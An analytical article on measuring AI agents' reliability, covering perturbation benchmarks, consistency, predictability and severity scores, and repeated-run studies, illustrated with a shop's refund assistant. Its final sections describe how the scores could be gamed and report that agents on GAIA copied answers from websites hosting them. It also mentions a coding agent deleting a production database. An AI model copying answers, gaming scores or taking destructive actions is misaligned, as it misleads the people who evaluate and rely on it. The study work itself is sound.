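Averaged over all seven kinds of perturbation, accuracy declined gradually up to level 4 and then dropped sharply at level 5. Between the unchanged problems and level 5, it fell from 98% to 65% for o4-mini, from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 89% to 41% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 72% to 41% for Phi-4-mini. Level 5 includes questions that rest on an impossible premise, and most of the models failed almost all of these, so the sharp drop may partly reflect those questions rather than a general collapse under stress.

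Such questions are a different kind of test rather than a stronger version of the same perturbation. The five levels of unanswerable questions are categories: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value that nobody can know yet, an entity that doesn't exist, and an impossible premise. Golsefid notes that their order does not measure severity. If impossible premises had been level 1, all four models would have had a Collapse Point of 1 for unanswerable questions.

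The mix of tests also changes between levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 75% at every level on the five kinds of perturbation that involve neither conflicting instructions nor unanswerable questions. Its overall accuracy at level 5 was 46%, which is possible only if those other two kinds make up more than a third of the tests at that level, compared with 22% of the whole test suite. The changing mix therefore accounts for part of the sharp drop in the overall curve. The curves for individual kinds of perturbation are more informative, except for unanswerable questions, which have no natural order.

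### Sudden failures behind a smooth average

A curve that falls smoothly may still consist of sudden failures on individual messages. Suppose the shop tests 100 messages at five levels of messiness, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. This same curve could arise in two ways. Every message might get slightly harder at each level, so that at level 3 the assistant handles each one correctly in 70% of runs. Or the assistant might go from always right to always wrong on ten more messages at each level, while its results on the rest stay the same.

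A fully deterministic assistant gets any given message either always right or always wrong, so it can only produce the curve through such switches. With an assistant that samples its replies, the shop would have to run each message many times at every level to find out whether switches produce the curve. Golsefid's experiment can't settle this for its arithmetic problems, because each model answered each altered problem only once.

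When average accuracy declines gradually, the shop can see it slip from 90% to 80% and step in before it gets worse. But a customer whose message has become too messy for the assistant still gets a wrong answer, with no warning unless the assistant signals that something is wrong.

### Signals and false alarms

The unanswerable questions test whether a model signals a problem, though they don't belong on a degradation curve. The four models recognized missing information 92% to 95% of the time, and they recognized that evidence in a question was fabricated 78% to 90% of the time. They did worse on values that nobody can know yet (36% to 74%) and on entities that don't exist (33% to 67%). Three of the models recognized only 7% or 8% of impossible premises, and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number instead. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, recognized 47%.

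The prompt's request for a final numerical answer may have encouraged the models to give one, but it did not stop them from pointing out missing information. GPT-4o-mini, one of the tested models, also graded these responses, and Golsefid recommends checking a sample of the grades against human judgments.

A model that declined every question would get full marks on unanswerable ones, so a test of signaling needs ordinary requests too. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests, and the assistant would decide 200 of them wrongly. It refers 150 of those 200 to an employee, along with 490 of the 9,800 it would have decided correctly. Employees handle 640 requests, fewer than a quarter of which needed their help, and 50 mistakes still reach customers without a warning. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how much employees' time and mistakes cost.

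A chatbot that fails without warning can harm a customer who has no reason to doubt its answer. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for travel to a family funeral. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. He bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused his claim because its policy ruled out refunds after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot had sounded confident and had no mechanism for deferring to the official policy.

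### Agents that work with flawed information

When a model carries out a long task, an unnoticed error can spread because each step builds on earlier ones. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models handle such errors when they act as agents, using software tools to complete tasks. It used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of work across various software applications.

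The researchers altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the descriptions of the tools. In each, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. Each model was tested on 300 altered tasks per benchmark, covering all 12 combinations. An automatic check was meant to ensure that each task still had the same goal and that an agent could still complete it. If necessary information was missing, for example, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

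This test can remove facts the agent needs as well as reword the input, so its results are not comparable with those for harmless rewordings. An agent that fails after a harmless rewording has reacted to a change that should make no difference, while one that fails after losing a necessary fact has failed to find or ask for it.

The table shows six of the models' scores before and after the alterations, with the relative loss in brackets. For example, a model that drops from 80 to 60 has a relative loss of 25%.

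| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
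| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

All ten models' scores fell on both benchmarks. The percentages in the last row are the drops in the average scores. On Toolathlon, the ten models' individual percentage drops average about 30%, which is higher than the drop in the average score because some models with low starting scores lost a large share of their points.

The figures for individual models are rough. GLM-5.2 completed only four of the 25 unaltered Toolathlon tasks, and each model attempted each of those tasks once. If GLM-5.2 had completed three, its loss would have been 41% instead of 56%, and if it had completed five, the loss would have been 65%. The 25 tasks may also not be typical, because the researchers selected them from a set of 79 based on whether all the runs finished within their computing budget.

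For the five models on which Xu and colleagues had detailed results, the most harmful alterations differed between the benchmarks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other alteration. On APEX-Agents, several alterations were about equally harmful, notably changes to the procedures and irrelevant additions.

Xu and colleagues compared the losses with scores on a general index of capability and found only a weak link, which was not statistically significant on either benchmark. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so this is poor evidence that capability doesn't matter. The results do suggest that a capability score can't replace a direct test. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, but one lost 4% on APEX-Agents and the other lost 47%.

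### Failures that the agent did not notice

To test whether agents detect such problems, Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the original task but failed an altered version. In 27 of them, the model's written reasoning never mentioned that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining case, it stated a problem, concluded that it could not finish the task, and stopped without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never raised the possibility that its instructions, context or tools had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was accepting a false value and using it in later steps.

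Another of their examples shows how an agent can overlook missing information. The task was to calculate how much value a company would gain by acquiring another. The buyer's shares trade at 17.1 times earnings, and it pays 4.5 times the acquired company's earnings of $466 million, so the answer is $(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6$ million dollars. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could search. The agent neither found it there nor asked for it, and answered with the purchase price, $4.5 \times 466 = 2{,}097$ million dollars.

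The audit's results are striking, but it covers only one model, which the researchers chose because it had the largest relative loss on APEX-Agents. It also includes only failures, so it can't show how often an agent notices a problem, asks about it and then succeeds. Some of the 30 failures may be due to ordinary variation between runs, because a single success on the original task doesn't guarantee another. The audit could also miss problems that the model detected but didn't write down.

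An agent may notice a problem more easily if something visibly breaks. With Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by only about 5. Xu and colleagues explain that a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no error message. This is plausible, but the sample is small. In 19 tests, these drops amount to net losses of four successes and one success.

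### When the tools fail

Error messages are themselves a kind of signal, and an agent has to respond to them sensibly. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tests this by combining repeated runs, rewording and simulated tool faults. The faults include timeouts, incomplete data and rate limits, which are refusals by a service that has received too many requests. The benchmark's reliability surface is

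$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda),$$

the average probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ runs of a task when the rewording has strength $\varepsilon$ and the faults have intensity $\lambda$. A run counts as a success if it leaves the system in the right state, such as a confirmed booking for the right passenger, whatever steps the agent took.

The experiment tested two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It used two runs per task and three strengths of rewording, with and without faults. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the strongest rewording, and to 84.0% when faults were added. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to about 88.8% with rewording.

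Most of the decline came with the mildest rewording, which used synonyms, different date formats and a new order of requirements. The decline was therefore not gradual on the benchmark's scale of rewording strength. But each value on that scale is a label for a set of edits, and nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 0.1 is as large as the step from 0.1 to 0.2.

These percentages also rest on few runs. Gemini's drop from 96.9% to 88.1% is a drop from 155 to 141 successes in 160 runs, all from the same 20 tasks. In a separate comparison of faults, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete data and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but differences of a few runs could be due to chance. Twenty artificial tasks are not nearly enough to support the advice to expect 70% to 80% in real use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark.

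In the failed runs, agents that hit a rate limit tended to abandon the task when they should have waited and tried again. A clear error message is of little use if the agent can't respond to it correctly.

Retrying can also cause harm. In Gupta's benchmark, a recoverable fault returns an error message without running the tool, so the agent can safely repeat the request. But at the shop, the connection could fail after the payment system has sent a refund and before the assistant receives the confirmation. An assistant that retries would then refund the headphones twice. A common safeguard is to give each refund a unique number, so the payment system can recognize and ignore a repeated request.

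### Severity and its average

A double refund and a misspelled name may both count as one failure. The severity score of Rabanser and colleagues takes the difference in harm into account. If $v$ is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule, and $\bar{w}$ is the average severity of those violations, the score is

$$S = 1 - v\,\bar{w}.$$

The severity is 0.25 for low harm, 0.5 for medium harm and 1 for high harm. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts.

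Suppose one assistant does the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks, while another does mild harm in 4%. Their scores are

$$1 - 0.01 \times 1 = 0.99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.99.$$

Out of 10,000 customers, 100 suffer the worst harm with one assistant and 400 suffer mild harm with the other, but both assistants get the same score.

Under these weights, one of the worst violations counts only as much as four mild ones. At the shop, a mild violation might be a wrong deadline that costs $5 of an employee's time to correct, and one of the worst might be a $2,000 refund to the wrong person. The 400 mild violations would then cost $2,000 in total, and the 100 severe ones would cost $200,000.

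The score also depends on how the evaluator sorts violations into the three classes. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read a record of each agent's actions and rate its errors from 0 to 10. Their instructions describe ratings of 6 to 8 as high severity and give the exposure of personal data as an example, but their formula treats ratings up to 8 as medium and gives them a weight of only 0.5.

Replacing the weights with real costs would help, but an average can still hide a rare disaster. Suppose one assistant makes 1,000 mistakes a year that cost $10 each. Another makes no small mistakes but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. Both have an expected loss of $10,000 a year. A large retailer might reasonably treat the two alike, but the second could bankrupt a small shop.

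Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a "set of triplets", each containing a possible event, its likelihood and its consequences. Such a list would distinguish the two assistants. Rabanser and colleagues cite this article as the basis of their score, but the score multiplies likelihood by severity and adds up the results, so it doesn't show how likely or severe each event is.

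They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in could make an agent look reliable even if it behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time. But the severity score is also an average, so that agent would still get 0.99 on it.

Averages are also hard to estimate when most of the harm comes from rare events. Suppose one request in 10,000 causes a $100,000 loss, so the average loss is $10 per request. About 90% of tests with 1,000 requests would include no such loss, giving an estimate of $0. Nearly all the others would include one, giving an estimate of $100, ten times the true average.

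Xu and colleagues found a milder example in token use. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on altered tasks, it used 73% more tokens on average than when it succeeded on the originals. The median hardly changed, because the increase came from a few runs that used far more tokens. Readers need both figures to see that token use rose sharply in a few runs rather than in all of them.

### Limiting harm in advance

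A better approach is to set a separate limit for each class of harm, so that a drop in mild errors can't offset a rise in severe ones. In US aviation, for example, according to Rabanser and colleagues, the more severe a failure is, the rarer it has to be, and regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Testing alone can't verify a very low limit, so restricting what the assistant can do is more practical for the shop. Ordinary software can block any refund above $200 until an employee approves it. It can also hold smaller refunds for a day so someone can cancel a mistaken one before the money leaves.

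A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total, because errors may come in clusters. If a sentence that tricks the assistant spreads on a forum and 500 people use it in a day, refunds of $200 each add up to $100,000. The shop could also cap the assistant's total refunds at $2,000 a day. After that, the assistant would have to tell customers that an employee will handle their request. It would stop paying refunds abruptly, but customers would know what was happening and the shop would lose at most $2,000 that day.

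## Whether these criteria add anything to accuracy

Measuring consistency, stability and severity takes many more runs than measuring accuracy. The extra work is worthwhile only if the results could not have been predicted from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest test of this in their study of 15 AI agents, which also includes their severity score.

### Twelve measures of 15 agents

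The study divides reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency: how similar repeated runs of the same task are
- robustness: how well accuracy holds up under rewordings, tool faults and changed data formats
- predictability: how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does

Consistency corresponds to sampling stability, and robustness includes perturbation stability. Predictability and safety correspond to signaled failure and limited harm.

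The agents ran on models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

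Rabanser and colleagues planned to run each task five times unchanged, and to have GPT-4o write five paraphrases of it that imitate real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which did not allow it and ran with their default settings. The consistency scores for reasoning models therefore include variation from ordinary sampling, while those for the other models include only variation from rounding, server load and similar causes. Rabanser and colleagues warn that the tests may overestimate the reliability of agents that run at higher temperatures.

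### Scoring consistent success

If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$C = (2p-1)^2.$$

If an agent's success rate on a task is $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the task's score is 1 minus twice that probability. At a success rate of 0.9, two runs disagree 18% of the time, so the score is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. A rate of 0.5 scores 0, and rates of 0 and 1 both score 1. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

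Five runs can't produce a success rate of 0.9. A task can only score 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, or 0.04 if two differ. Using so few runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. A task that it solves exactly half the time should score 0, but scores calculated from five runs average 0.20.

An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs did not all agree. Four readers noticed the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results.

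The score depends only on whether the agent succeeds each time, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question is scored as perfectly consistent, just like one that gives the same wrong answer five times.

### Accuracy and the other scores

The table shows six of the agents, with scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The combined score will come up again below.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Combined reliability |
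|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 62.2% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is a poor predictor of outcome consistency and prompt robustness. Across all 15 agents, its correlations with them are 0.43 and 0.12, respectively, and neither is statistically significant. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has the highest prompt robustness, 0.96.

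The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency because it fails most tasks every time. The same thing happens on GAIA alone, where Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* ranks an agent with 34.7% accuracy first for overall consistency. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. But smaller models also tend to have more tasks they never solve, which raises their scores under this formula.

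In the study, agents also chose similar actions from run to run but varied their order. For the agent with 80% accuracy, the similarity score was 0.79 for the mix of actions and 0.63 for their sequence. This gap is partly built into the measures, because two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, but not vice versa.

### A ratio of accuracies

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on the original wording:

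$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

A ratio of averages can't detect changes that cancel out, such as the 20 answers that changed in the shop's test while its accuracy stayed at 80%. Capping the ratio at 1 also biases the score downward. If rewording has no effect on an agent, its accuracy on the paraphrases will still be slightly higher or lower by chance. Drops lower the score but gains can't raise it above 1, so the agent will score slightly below 1 on average.

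Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives enough detail to reconstruct the underlying results. It lists an accuracy of 60.3%, an outcome consistency of 0.795 and a prompt robustness of 0.872. Five runs of 26 tasks can't produce the first two figures together. Three runs of each task fit all three figures, with 47 successes out of 78 on the original wording, 41 out of 78 on the paraphrases, and six tasks on which the runs disagreed. GPT-5.2 must then have solved 12 or 13 tasks every time and failed seven or eight every time. The prompt robustness of 0.872 reflects six fewer successes on the paraphrases, which could be due to chance.

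The weak correlation with accuracy is not enough to show that these scores are informative, because random numbers would also be unrelated to accuracy. Stronger evidence would be agents keeping roughly the same scores on a second set of tasks, or low scores predicting problems after release. Rabanser and colleagues match some well-known failures, such as a coding agent deleting a company's production database, to measures that could have given a warning. But they did this in hindsight and did not run the tests on the systems that failed.

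### The objection that capability is enough

Two models can be equally accurate while one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. A skeptic could accept this and still see no need for a separate measure of consistency, because reliability should follow as developers make models more capable. A model that gets everything right is also consistent, and it can rightly express full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues answer that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain so because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

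How well the objection holds away from the limit depends on how much outcome consistency can vary at a given accuracy $a$. Consistency is lowest, at $(2a-1)^2$, when the agent has the same success rate on every task. It reaches 1 when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Largest possible disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
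| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

An agent with 80% accuracy, about the level of the best agents in the study, can have almost any level of outcome consistency. At 99% accuracy, two runs can disagree on at most 2% of tasks, which leaves little room for inconsistency. This weakens the reply about ever harder benchmarks, because a shop doesn't need its assistant to solve the hardest tasks researchers can invent. If the assistant handles 99.9% of real refund requests correctly, a separate consistency score adds almost nothing for that job.

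Stability under rewording is different, because a model that scores 100% on one set of wordings can still fail on others. The objection holds only if the accuracy test includes the rewordings that customers will use, which makes it a stability test as well. High accuracy also doesn't limit harm, because the one refund in a thousand that goes wrong could be very large. In the AgentPerturb study, a general capability score was a poor predictor of how much agents' performance fell when their instructions or tools were faulty.

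### Systematic and variable errors

Equally accurate agents can need different repairs, and repeated runs help to tell them apart. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs of a task, its error rate on that task splits into two parts:

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The error has a systematic part, $(1-p)^2$, which statisticians call the squared bias, and a variable part, $p(1-p)$, which they call the variance. Suppose two assistants each fail 20% of the time. One handles every refund correctly but always fails on exchanges, which make up 20% of requests, so its errors are entirely systematic. The other has a 20% chance of failing on any request ($p = 0.8$), so 4 percentage points of its failure rate are systematic and 16 are variable.

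The shop can fix the first assistant's service by sending every exchange to an employee. It has no way to know which of the second assistant's requests to send. Retrying would help the second assistant if the shop had a way to check whether an attempt succeeded, but it would not help the first assistant handle exchanges.

Averaged over tasks, the variable part equals $(1-C)/4$, where $C$ is the agent's outcome consistency. The published scores are therefore enough to split the errors of any agent in the study:

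| Accuracy | Total error | Variable part | Systematic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 20 points | 4 points | 16 points |
| 50.3% | 50 points | 11 points | 38 points |
| 16.7% | 83 points | 5 points | 78 points |

Rounding accounts for the missing point in the middle row. The variable parts are somewhat too small, because three to five runs show less variation than a long series would. The split also counts half the failures on a fifty-fifty task as systematic. Even so, these agents mostly fail on the same tasks each time. This is hard to reconcile with Princeton's summary that agents "still fail unpredictably in practice", at least if "unpredictably" means that a second run would end differently. Someone who has never seen an agent attempt a task may still be unable to predict the result.

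### Ten attempts at the same desktop task

Repetition matters more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications. In ten attempts per task, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so the result depended on the run for about 42% of the tasks.

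The researchers then looked for the causes, mostly with three runs per task. To test whether random sampling was one of them, they ran three small models with greedy decoding and batch-invariant software, which should make a model respond identically to identical inputs. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Results still varied between runs, presumably because the computer did not behave identically each time and a slightly different screen can lead to a different click. Exact reproducibility of the model therefore did not make the agents reliable.

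Ambiguous instructions also mattered. Using each task's grading program, the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success.

| Model and instructions | Average success | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5, clarified | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, clarified | 73.1% | 67.3% |
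| Kimi K2.5, original | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5, clarified | 55.5% | 38.2% |

Some of the apparent unreliability comes from the test. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grading program accepts only one, an agent that sometimes picks the other looks inconsistent. Real customers also write ambiguous requests, but unlike a benchmark, they can answer questions. When a simulated user gave targeted feedback after failed attempts and allowed up to five retries, GPT-5's average success rate rose to 73.0%, and it solved 63.2% of tasks in all three runs.

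Claude Sonnet 4.6 with clarified instructions practically matched that result's average success, at 73.1%, but solved 67.3% of tasks in all three runs. Average success doesn't capture this gap of 4 points, but the gap is small next to the differences in average success between the models. In this experiment, accuracy gives a good first estimate of how often an agent will succeed three times running, and repeated runs refine that estimate.

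### One number for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score as the simple average of their consistency, predictability and robustness measures, excluding safety. They report that this score has improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy has climbed, and conclude that capability gains do not automatically bring reliability.

Across the 15 agents, the combined reliability score correlates with accuracy at 0.92, so an agent's accuracy predicts its score quite well. But two of the score's component measures, outcome consistency and prompt robustness, are only weakly related to accuracy.

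Predictability is the reason. After each task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded, and the study compares this with the result. If $c$ is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the predictability score is

$$1 - \text{average of } (c-y)^2.$$

An agent that reports 90% confidence after every task gets a predictability score of $0.19 + 0.80a$ at accuracy $a$, which is 0.83 if it solves 80% of tasks and 0.35 if it solves 20%. An overconfident agent's predictability therefore rises with its accuracy, even if it gets no better at judging when it is likely to fail. In the study, predictability and accuracy have a correlation of 0.93. Predictability also varies much more between agents (0.43 to 0.84) than consistency (0.69 to 0.84) or robustness (0.84 to 0.99), so it largely determines the ranking.

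The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends on the scale too. The highest combined score is 0.87, but the least accurate agent, which solves one task in six, already has a score of 0.69. This leaves little room for improvement on the scale.

Robustness starts especially high, with most agents scoring close to 1, partly because the test of tool faults is mild. The researchers set out to disrupt 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing software automatically retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail for only $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$ of disrupted calls, so the agent gets an error in about 2% of all its calls.

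Agents with the same combined score can also behave very differently. Two agents in the study score 0.80, but one has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and a prompt robustness of 0.96, while the other has 0.69 and 0.80. A company whose customers phrase requests in many ways might prefer the first, while one that has to treat identical requests alike would prefer the second. Rabanser and colleagues call equal weights a default and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter to them. They also suggest that companies set minimum levels for consistency and safety before releasing an agent. Like separate limits for each class of harm, these minimums prevent a high score on one measure from offsetting a low score on another.

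### Raising a score without improving the agent

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimize for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and their formulas would sometimes make this easy.

Consistency improves if an agent starts failing every time on tasks that it used to solve only some of the time. If GPT-5.2 always failed the six τ-bench tasks on which its runs disagreed, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.795 to a perfect 1, but its accuracy would fall from 60% to 50% or less. Pass^k doesn't reward this, because it counts only consistent success.

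An agent's prompt robustness score improves if the agent does worse on the original wording. GPT-5.2, for example, would get a perfect score if it solved 41 of the 78 original runs instead of 47. A developer could more plausibly raise the score by training a model on paraphrases in GPT-4o's style. That would help users who write like GPT-4o's imitation of them, but perhaps no one else.

Predictability is the easiest criterion to exploit. An agent that reports its own accuracy, $a$, as its confidence after every task scores $1 - a(1-a)$. For the least accurate agent in the study, always reporting 17% would raise predictability from 0.43 to 0.86. Its combined score would rise from 0.69 to 0.83, moving it from last place to seventh even though it completed no more tasks. The constant warning would be accurate overall and even useful, but it would not tell the user which of the agent's answers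 to trust. The study's separate discrimination score, which measures whether an agent is more confident about its successes than its failures, would fall to 0.5, the level of guessing, but it is not part of the combined score.

Measuring accuracy does not protect against a different kind of cheating, in which an agent copies the answers. While checking their software, the researchers found that agents working on GAIA had access to the correct answers in a file next to the task and on public websites. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted them. An agent that copies the answer every time will look accurate, consistent and robust to rewording, but those results will not carry over to a task with no answer to copy. The researchers removed the answers from the file, blocked common websites that host them, and published new results.
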